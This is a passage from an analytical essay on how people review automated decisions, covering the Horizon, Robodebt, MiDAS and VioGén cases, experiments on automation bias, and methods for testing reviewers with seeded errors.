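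Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, because courts hadn't always demanded much under it. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working. The Post Office could have called someone from Fujitsu to give similar assurances about Horizon, as it did at Misra's trial.

But the presumption affects what happens when nobody produces the records. At present, if the fault log stays with the supplier, the court still assumes that the computer worked. If the prosecution had to prove reliability once someone raised a reasonable challenge, the missing log would count against the prosecution. That would give a careless or overconfident prosecutor a reason to look for it, though a dishonest one could still hide it.

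### What happened in 2026

Campaigners tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed Amendment 61, which would have brought back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript from a website that republishes the parliamentary record, shows that she withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she might find another solution.

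Chakrabarti returned in March with a more flexible version, Amendment 21. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge it. She withdrew this amendment too. In the debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, but said this approach would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

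The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Two days later the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the group of judges and lawyers that writes the rules, approved draft amendments on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe these as rules to promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Those sections set conditions for admitting business records and machine output that depends on information a person supplied. One of them expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Such rules could make prosecutors more careful about what they submit, but would not remove the presumption.

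Even that change has been slow to arrive. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change the rules on hearsay, where the draft belonged. English criminal courts therefore still presume that a computer worked correctly, six years after the Post Office lost in the High Court.

### The case for keeping some presumption

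Ministers of both main parties have resisted abolition because, in the words of the former minister Viscount Camrose, "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent". Baroness Kidron, who supported both amendments, quoted him in a speech on Parallel Parliament. A single assault case might include phone messages, footage from a shop's camera, a log of the emergency call and a hospital record. If the prosecution had to call a witness to prove that each system was working, the trial would take longer and cost more, usually to establish something nobody doubted. The Ministry of Justice notes that rape cases often rely on digital evidence, so complainants would bear some of the delay. The old section 69 also applied to whichever party relied on the document, so a defendant whose phone placed him in another town would have had to prove that the phone was working.

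The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee likewise discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. This is a strong objection to Amendment 61, but a much weaker one to Amendment 21, which required no proof where nobody challenged the evidence. Defendants could still challenge every device to cause delay, so the remaining question is how much a defendant must show before the other side has to justify its system.

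Bentham's Gaze supports a two-stage process for cases that depend on computer evidence which someone has challenged on reasonable grounds. The party relying on the system would first disclose records that a well-run system should already have, such as known bugs, audits and controls on changes. The court would move on to a detailed examination only if these records revealed poor management, too many bugs or a relevant fault. In a Horizon case, the first stage would have covered Fujitsu's error log. According to Bentham's Gaze, the cost would be small because the documents already exist. Somebody would still have to search them and explain them to a court.

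Lord Arbuthnot argued that criminal courts still function in countries with stricter rules on digital evidence. Reading from a letter the minister had sent him, he told peers that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. The comparison shows that stricter rules are workable, but he gave no figures for delays or wrongful convictions, and criminal procedure in France and Germany differs greatly from England's.

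The ministry's call for evidence raised the possibility of treating text messages differently from software-generated evidence. The presumption would be easier to defend for text messages. Someone who supposedly sent a text can usually say whether they wrote it, and the recipient's phone should hold a copy. A sub-postmaster had no second copy of Horizon's total, so she couldn't test it without the supplier's help.

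American rule-makers have considered drawing a similar line. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) published a proposed Rule 707 for the federal courts. Machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the standard for expert evidence if the same statement from a person would count as expert testimony. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. The committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action for now, and the committee is still studying a revised version of the rule.

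### Robodebt

A benefit agency can put the burden of proof on the citizen even when no rule of evidence does. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to find people whose earnings didn't match what they had reported to the welfare agency. The agency had made such comparisons for years, but its staff had investigated the discrepancies and could require employers to supply payroll records. Under Robodebt, the agency dropped most of this work and wrote to the benefit recipient, who had to explain the discrepancy. If he didn't supply payslips or bank records, the software calculated a debt by spreading his annual earnings evenly over the fortnights he was recorded as employed.

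That calculation can't work for people with irregular earnings, because Australian benefits depend on what someone earned in each fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then gets no shifts and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. In this simplified version, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. She correctly receives A$6,500. Averaging turns her income into A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$100 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates that she owes A$5,200, although every report she made was true.

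The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that calculating debts from averaged income didn't fit the legislation. Tribunal members began ruling against such debts in 2017, but the government didn't appeal, and because rulings at that level weren't published, other recipients couldn't rely on them. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

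Early in the Robodebt scheme, officials acknowledged that about 20% of people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing after they explained themselves. Critics called this a 20% error rate, while the department regarded the letters as only requests for information. The figure leaves out everyone who paid a false debt because they couldn't find a payslip from years before.

The later figure comes from the 2021 settlement of a class action, in which the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It covers debts that were based wholly or partly on averaging. All of these people received a demand that the government had no lawful basis to make, but some may have owed something on a proper calculation, so the figure doesn't show how many owed nothing.

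### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which automated accusations of fraud as well as debts. The software compared claimants' records with information from employers and flagged discrepancies, sometimes from years earlier. According to the allegations a federal appeals court considered in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), it then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended, and found that they had committed fraud if they didn't answer within ten days. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly across a quarter, much as Robodebt spread them across a year.

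Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive. MiDAS inferred that intention from a discrepancy and a missed deadline, and the claimant had to appeal to overturn the finding.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, about 44,000 in total. The 93% error rate given in some reports comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 of the automated findings.

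These percentages cover only people whom the agency had already found to have committed fraud, so they don't measure how often MiDAS got unemployment claims wrong overall. A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been paid correctly, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake. Human involvement may not explain the gap between 85% and 44%, because staff may have dealt with different kinds of cases. The agency still reversed nearly half of the findings that involved staff, so human participation didn't guarantee a correct finding.

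In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

| | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated what a branch should hold | Averaged earnings and calculated debts | Flagged discrepancies and made findings of fraud |
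| Who had to disprove the output | The sub-postmaster | The benefit recipient | The claimant |
| What that person needed | The supplier's records of faults | Old payslips or bank records | A timely answer, then an appeal |
| What silence led to | A debt, and sometimes a prosecution | A debt | A finding of fraud with penalties |

### Biased people and missing checks

Describing all three cases as automation bias would sometimes blame the psychology of people who never saw the file. One way to tell whether automation bias explains a case is to ask whether the result would change if every member of staff were replaced with someone careful and sceptical but the rules stayed the same.

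Training staff to trust computers less would not have prevented most Robodebt debts or the 40,195 automatic findings in Michigan, because the software completed those decisions without them. Some Robodebt staff were already sceptical. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. The remedy was to stop the software from issuing debts that nobody had checked.

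Horizon was different, because people handled every prosecution. Investigators could have asked Fujitsu for fault records, and prosecutors could have refused to charge someone on the evidence of a shortfall alone. Some may have sincerely deferred to the computer, but others had a reason to protect the Post Office's money or reputation. The records can help to separate these cases by showing whether an investigator knew of a fault and kept quiet about it, which isn't automation bias. An investigator who never asked about faults may have trusted the system too much.

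The people who designed Robodebt and MiDAS might still have had automation bias. A manager who removes human checks because she assumes the software is right makes the same mistake as an officer who skips one, and harms far more people. But she might instead remove them to save money, and the Royal Commission found that expected budget savings were a large part of Robodebt's appeal. An investigation should therefore look at who approved removing a check and what evidence they had at the time that the software was accurate.

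### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the person closest to it often gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

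One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal mistakes while flying by hand. Much of the public discussion centred on those mistakes. Elish pointed out that the automation had contributed to them by leaving pilots with little practice at flying manually at high altitude and then handing them control in difficult conditions.

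The officer with 70 files a day is in a similar position. Her target obliges her to accept four outputs she knows are wrong, and her name goes on all four. If one of them becomes a scandal, the office can point to her as the human who approved it. The sub-postmasters were worse off, because they had to sign accounts produced by software they couldn't inspect, and the Post Office then used their signatures against them.

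The idea could also excuse reviewers who deserve some of the blame, such as one who had an hour, the right documents and the power to reject an output, but approved it unread. Whether a reviewer is a scapegoat depends on her authority as well as her time and information, so an investigator should also ask whether managers had punished colleagues who rejected outputs. The Straits Times mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This requirement could be a real check or a crumple zone, depending on how many changes each engineer has to review and what happens to one who keeps sending them back.

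## Testing whether reviewers catch a system's errors

An office can test whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them outputs it knows are wrong. Researchers do this in three main ways, each suited to a different question.

Suppose 300 benefits officers each judge the file of an honest claimant. One hundred see only the file, another hundred also see a false fraud alert from a computer, and the rest see the same alert but believe it came from a colleague. Ten officers in the first group refuse the claim, compared with 40 in each of the other two.

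| Design | Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against no advice | Computer alert or no alert | 40% and 10% wrongly refuse | Effect of the system: 30 points |
| Same advice, different label | Computer's alert or colleague's alert | 40% and 40% wrongly refuse | Effect of the source: none |
| Seeded errors | Known false alerts, caught or missed | 60% catch the error | Detection rate |

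These officers rely far too much on the alert, but a study that only compared alerts labelled as coming from a computer with alerts labelled as coming from a colleague would find no automation bias. The officers trust a computer no more than a colleague, though they may trust both too much.

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real or realistic cases. The share of reviewers who catch it can also mislead, because some would have made the same wrong decision without the system. Here 40% of officers missed the error and wrongly refused the claim, but 10% would have refused it without any alert, so the alert accounts for only 30 of every 40 wrong refusals.

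Comparing decisions made with and without a system's advice measures the harm or benefit of introducing the system, but it doesn't show whether the effect depends on the advice coming from a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two researchers in public administration, point out that a score from a human expert might have had the same effect. Averaging results over right and wrong advice can also hide how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

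In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, by measuring the effects of right and wrong advice separately. Participants solved reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with participants who had no chatbot, those who had one were about 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

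That is good evidence that people relied on the chatbot, but accuracy scores can't show whether they surrendered their judgment to it or sensibly decided to trust it because they found a puzzle too hard.

### When the label makes no difference

AI-written text can influence people a good deal even when its label has no effect, so a null result on labels doesn't show that readers are unaffected by the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, it made no difference whether the label named an AI system or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. The messages still moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average,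 though being persuaded isn't necessarily a mistake.

The best-known experiments on labels in public administration are Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers’ Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, asked 605 members of an online panel to act as the board of an imaginary secondary school and choose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who followed the score had to set aside contrary evidence. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

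Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, which they defined as following the algorithm more readily than the consultants, but they could have missed a small difference. With about 600 people, they had a 70% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the odds of following the advice, such as 50% of participants following the algorithm compared with 40% following the consultants. About a quarter of participants also couldn't remember afterwards which kind of advice they had received, which would weaken any effect of the label.

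### Advice that fits a stereotype

A second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the test and also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, while others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Participants were more likely to follow the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people adopt advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. The effect didn't differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the consultants.

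The published version, *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), added a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same test on civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from the online panel, or may have guessed what the experiment was about.

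Some American experiments had similar results to the second Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe work by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant high-risk or a white defendant low-risk. Those experiments compared the algorithm with no advice, so they couldn't show whether a human adviser would have had the same effect.

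The overall rate at which reviewers accept false alerts can hide selective adherence. If officers accept 60% of false alerts about people with Dutch names and 80% of those about people with Moroccan names, the overall rate for an even mix is 70%, which doesn't show who bears the extra errors. An office can detect the difference by seeding the same error in files that are identical except for the names.

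### Greek teachers and harsh grades

A label can also matter more for some errors than for others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each graded one student exercise that came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the proper grade. The suggested grade was three points too harsh in some versions, where four answers were right, and three points too lenient in others, where only one was. Before grading, each teacher was told, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system.

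When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were about 1.6 points from the proper grade if they thought the suggestion came from AI and 1.4 points if they thought it came from a colleague, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.50. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports this as 22%, which is 0.30 as a share of the distance from the proper grade when teachers thought the suggestion came from a colleague. It doesn't mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the grade.

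When the suggested grade was too lenient, teachers were off by about 1.8 points if it was labelled as AI's and about 1.9 if it was labelled as a colleague's. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval included an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.

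The lenient grades also show why finding no effect from the label isn't reassuring. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be three points too high, and under either label the average teacher was nearly two points too high, even though every answer was already marked. Some teachers may just be generous graders, and the experiment can't show how much of the error came from the suggested grade because no group graded the exercise without one.

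It is also unclear why harshness mattered. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence", and the paper's statistical analysis attributes much of the effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The teachers also gave their ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have rated the graders partly to justify that choice.

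The effect of the AI label on harsh grades looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School calls this one of the most striking findings, but Goulas and colleagues warn that some of the differences between groups are uncertain. The contrast between harsh and lenient grades also needs to be replicated. The study's public plan, Goulas and Megalokonomou's *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (2024), describes 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and doesn't mention whether the errors would be harsh or lenient.

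### West Point cadets

Training might help reviewers resist wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets, tested in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and taken part in a nine-country survey in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They usually then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

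In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The difference between the cadets and the public may come partly from skill rather than trust, because the cadets were much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also all at one American institution and took the test three years later. The researchers acknowledge that they can't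 prove that training made the difference.

Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for the AI system than for the human analyst. But cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Chance decided whether the advice was right in the experiment, so these descriptions could not help cadets judge it. In an office where such descriptions are true, responding to them would be sensible.

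Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it appears to count everyone who kept their answer when the advice was right, including people whose first answer already agreed with it.

### Which errors people catch

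The largest of these experiments shows how much detection depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and these contained four errors.

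Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit. They caught about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. When they had to apply one of the rules in the instructions to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%.

Automation bias doesn't fully explain the last result. In another table the AI figure was correct, but workers needed to understand a technical distinction to see why, and only 21% accepted it. People who blindly trusted the machine would have accepted it. These workers mostly seem to have misunderstood the rules, which would probably lead to errors with or without a machine.

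Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a rejection involved. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but also made fewer false corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and the difference was not significant in a fuller statistical model. The extra work would still have made review worse for an office that cares much more about missed errors than about false corrections.

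Workers who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier, in a survey that only 1,230 of the participants answered. More than half of the figures in the scored tables were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the same suspicion might do more harm than good.

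### Incentives and real work

Participants in experiments usually have little to gain from being right. Beck and colleagues tested whether an incentive would matter by offering half their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference. But an average worker could expect to earn only 7.5 pence from the offer, on top of £1.95 for the task, and a bonus can't help someone who doesn't understand the rule. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a doctor who might lose a patient or an officer who might lose her job would behave.

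In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they were right. Performance improved, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Better incentives may reduce over-reliance without removing it.

Professionals doing their own work may behave differently from online workers. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. They observed that the bias was weaker when experts did their real tasks, and suggested incentives as a likely reason. This is a reason not to apply students' error rates to judges, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because the studies that used experts generally also used realistic tasks. Comparing them with studies of laypeople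 can't separate the effects of knowledge, realism and incentives.

The Greek teachers are a partial counterexample, since grading is their real work and the AI label still affected them. But no student would receive the grade, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Real work can also make reliance worse. An officer with a target of 70 files a day has stronger incentives than any volunteer, and many of those incentives favour accepting the system's output.

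To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to give experts and laypeople the same cases and randomly vary the time available and the consequences of a mistake. An office can run a simpler test by planting errors in files in its ordinary queue, keeping the usual targets and forms. A supervisor must be able to intercept each of these files before it affects anyone.

### Too many errors in the test

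Experiments usually contain far more errors than a working system would. The suggested grade was wrong for every Greek teacher, and Skitka's cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them, but people who keep meeting errors may start looking for them. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's review, in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who catch most of the errors in a test may therefore catch a smaller share once errors are rare.

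Beck and colleagues found no sign that a system's early record mattered. The first three AI figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but both groups treated the next seven alike. Those three figures took only a few minutes to check, so the result may not apply to an officer who has seen 2,000 correct alerts in a row and has had much longer to become inattentive.

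Even if reviewers stay equally careful, their rejections are less likely to be justified when errors are rare. Suppose they catch 75% of wrong outputs and mistakenly reject 5% of correct ones. In a test with 60 wrong outputs and 540 correct ones, they rightly reject 45 and mistakenly reject 27, so 63% of their rejections are justified. If the live system is wrong only 1% of the time, then in 10,000 files they rightly reject 75 outputs and mistakenly reject 495, so only 13% of their rejections are justified. An office should therefore report both the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of correct outputs rejected, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

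### Working out a seeded-error test

Suppose an office seeds 60 errors and its reviewers catch 45. The detection rate is 45/60, or 75%, but another 60 errors might have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95% of repeated tests. A common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

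Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of seeded errors (60) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 63% to 84%. If the system produces 100 wrong outputs a year, the reviewers might let through between 16 and 37 of them.

That range assumes that each error is caught or missed independently of the others. If six reviewers see ten errors each, the results will probably cluster by reviewer, because some reviewers are more careful than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same reviewer, 60 errors provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 58% to 87%. Spreading the errors over more reviewers would narrow it.

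The interval also applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. Suppose the office seeded 22 typing mistakes, 33 figures from the wrong place and five errors that break a rule. At the detection rates Beck and colleagues found, reviewers would catch about 45 of the 60, which is again 75%. If half of the live system's errors broke a rule and the rest were evenly divided between the other two kinds, reviewers with the same detection rates would catch only about 55%, well below the bottom of the interval.

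Reporting each kind of error separately would reveal the problem, but it can leave very few examples of each kind. If the test includes three examples of a rare error and reviewers catch all three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 29% (the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval). To show by the same method that the rate is at least 90%, the office would need about 36 examples with no misses.

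The test can't measure how often reviewers catch errors that nobody has thought to plant. A software update might start attaching one claimant's earnings to another claimant's file, and reviewers who are good at spotting wrong digits may have no reason to suspect it. Planting past errors doesn't solve this, because the office knows only about the errors that somebody caught, which were probably the easier ones. To find the others, the office has to reinvestigate a random sample of the outputs its reviewers accepted.

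## Reading the records of public systems in use

An office can seed errors to test what reviewers catch, and use its own records to see what they did with real cases. Very good and very bad reviewers can have the same override rate, which many offices look at first because it is easy to count.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 of them wrong. Its reviewers override 50 outputs, so they agree with it 95% of the time. The number of errors left at the end depends entirely on which 50 they chose:

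| Outputs the reviewers override | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 at random (average result) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| 50 correct ones | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Each correct override removes an error and each incorrect one adds one. If both kinds of error are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct. A manager who sees that staff agree with the system 95% of the time and tells them to challenge it more often could therefore make the office's decisions worse.

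### What to record

To find out which row of the table an office is in, an investigator needs five things for each case: the reviewer's first judgment, the system's output, the final decision, the later outcome and the time the reviewer spent.

Reviewers have to record their first judgment before they see the system's output. Suppose one officer disagrees with the system on 50 files out of 1,000 and overrides it on all 50. Another disagrees on 150 out of 1,000, gives way on 100 and overrides the other 50. Both end up agreeing with the system 95% of the time, but only the second changed her mind because of it. Her 100 changes are the ones to check for automation bias, and nobody could find them without a record of her first judgments.

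The office should save the output as it appeared on the screen, because recalculating it later from corrected data may give a different answer. Time records can overstate how long a review took. Someone may have read a file for only two of the 20 minutes it was open, but they can't have reviewed it closely if they closed it after 15 seconds.

Outcomes are usually the hardest data to get. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. Researchers can't simply use the defendants a judge released to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done, because she may have noticed something about the jailed ones that isn't in the data.

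The output can also change the outcome it predicts. If police protect a woman because of her high risk score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer goes through a list of yes-or-no questions with her, such as whether the man used a weapon. A formula turns the answers into one of five risk levels, which helps determine how much protection she gets. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues report that, under the rules in force before 2025, police had to reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30 days.

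Accounts of VioGén often report that officers keep its risk level 95% of the time. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary of an outside audit by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, concludes from this figure that the algorithm is in effect making the decision. The full audit (Eticas, 2024) attributes the figure to Jorge Zurita Bayona, whose 2014 doctoral thesis was on predicting risk. *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* both attribute it to a 2014 study.

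A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents "about 95%" as the newspaper's own finding. It gives no date or sample, so readers can't tell whether the figure is a new count or the old one.

The 2014 figure is for a version of VioGén that police no longer use. In March 2019 the interior ministry added a second calculation that was designed to detect the risk of a lethal attack and could raise the risk level automatically. According to Catanzaro, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Where an officer would once have raised a woman's level by hand, the software might now have already done it, and the agreement rate would go up even if officers were just as careful as before.

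The rate also leaves out any judgment officers use in filling in the form. A frightened woman may give an unclear answer about threats, and the officer has to mark the item as present or absent. If he thinks she is in danger, he may mark it as present and then accept the higher score. The records would then show that he agreed with a score his view had helped to produce. Over 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, so unclear answers may be common.

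How often officers agree with the system also depends on whether they can lower the risk level as well as raise it. Eticas and Catanzaro both describe officers as able to raise it. Suppose VioGén rates the risk too low for 50 women in 1,000 and too high for another 50. If officers can only raise levels, even one who makes no mistakes will correct the first 50 ratings and leave the other 950 unchanged, so he will agree with the system 95% of the time.

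In at least one case, however, officers lowered the algorithm's rating. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 court ruling against the interior ministry over the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further enquiries. The override made her less safe, but anyone counting overrides as signs of independent judgment would have included it.

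### What the deaths can show

Some women died after police accepted a low risk rating. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), another reprint from the New York Times, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her at low risk, and the police accepted its rating. This fits automation bias, since the officers had evidence of serious violence. But they might have judged the risk to be low without the software, and the score and decision would match in either case.

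Collections of such cases don't show how well the system works. In 2014 the newspaper El Mundo published a leaked judicial document on 15 women killed that year after reporting their attackers. Catanzaro reports that 14 of them were rated at low or unspecified risk. In late 2024, about 85% of all women with active cases were in the low-risk groups. If the share was similar in 2014, about 13 of the 15 would have had low ratings even if the scores had no connection with homicide. A count of 14 is therefore about what a useless predictor of homicide would produce, though a useful one could produce it too if police protection had saved women with high ratings.

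Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the beginning, argues that the system should be judged on new assaults, because homicides are too rare to predict. Juan José López Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, estimates the chance that a man will kill a woman after she reports him at about one in 10,000. In 2017 his team reported AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8 for VioGén's predictions of further violence. These are better than chance, but they come from people who helped to build the system.

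Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the system. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit in 2018, and when nothing came of the offer, it used interviews and public records instead. It counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported abuse but had not been given a risk level that led to police protection, though VioGén did not exist for the first four of those years. López Ossorio told the BBC that nobody could interpret the system without its data. That is a fair criticism of the audit, but it is also a reason to give auditors access to the data.

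Courts receive VioGén's ratings too. In 2018 a judge in Castellón refused to stop a man from seeing his two daughters, partly because police had rated the risk as low. Seven months later the man killed them both. A judge in Malaga told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low ratings. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, said nobody has systematically studied how the police or the courts use VioGén.

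### The 2025 overhaul

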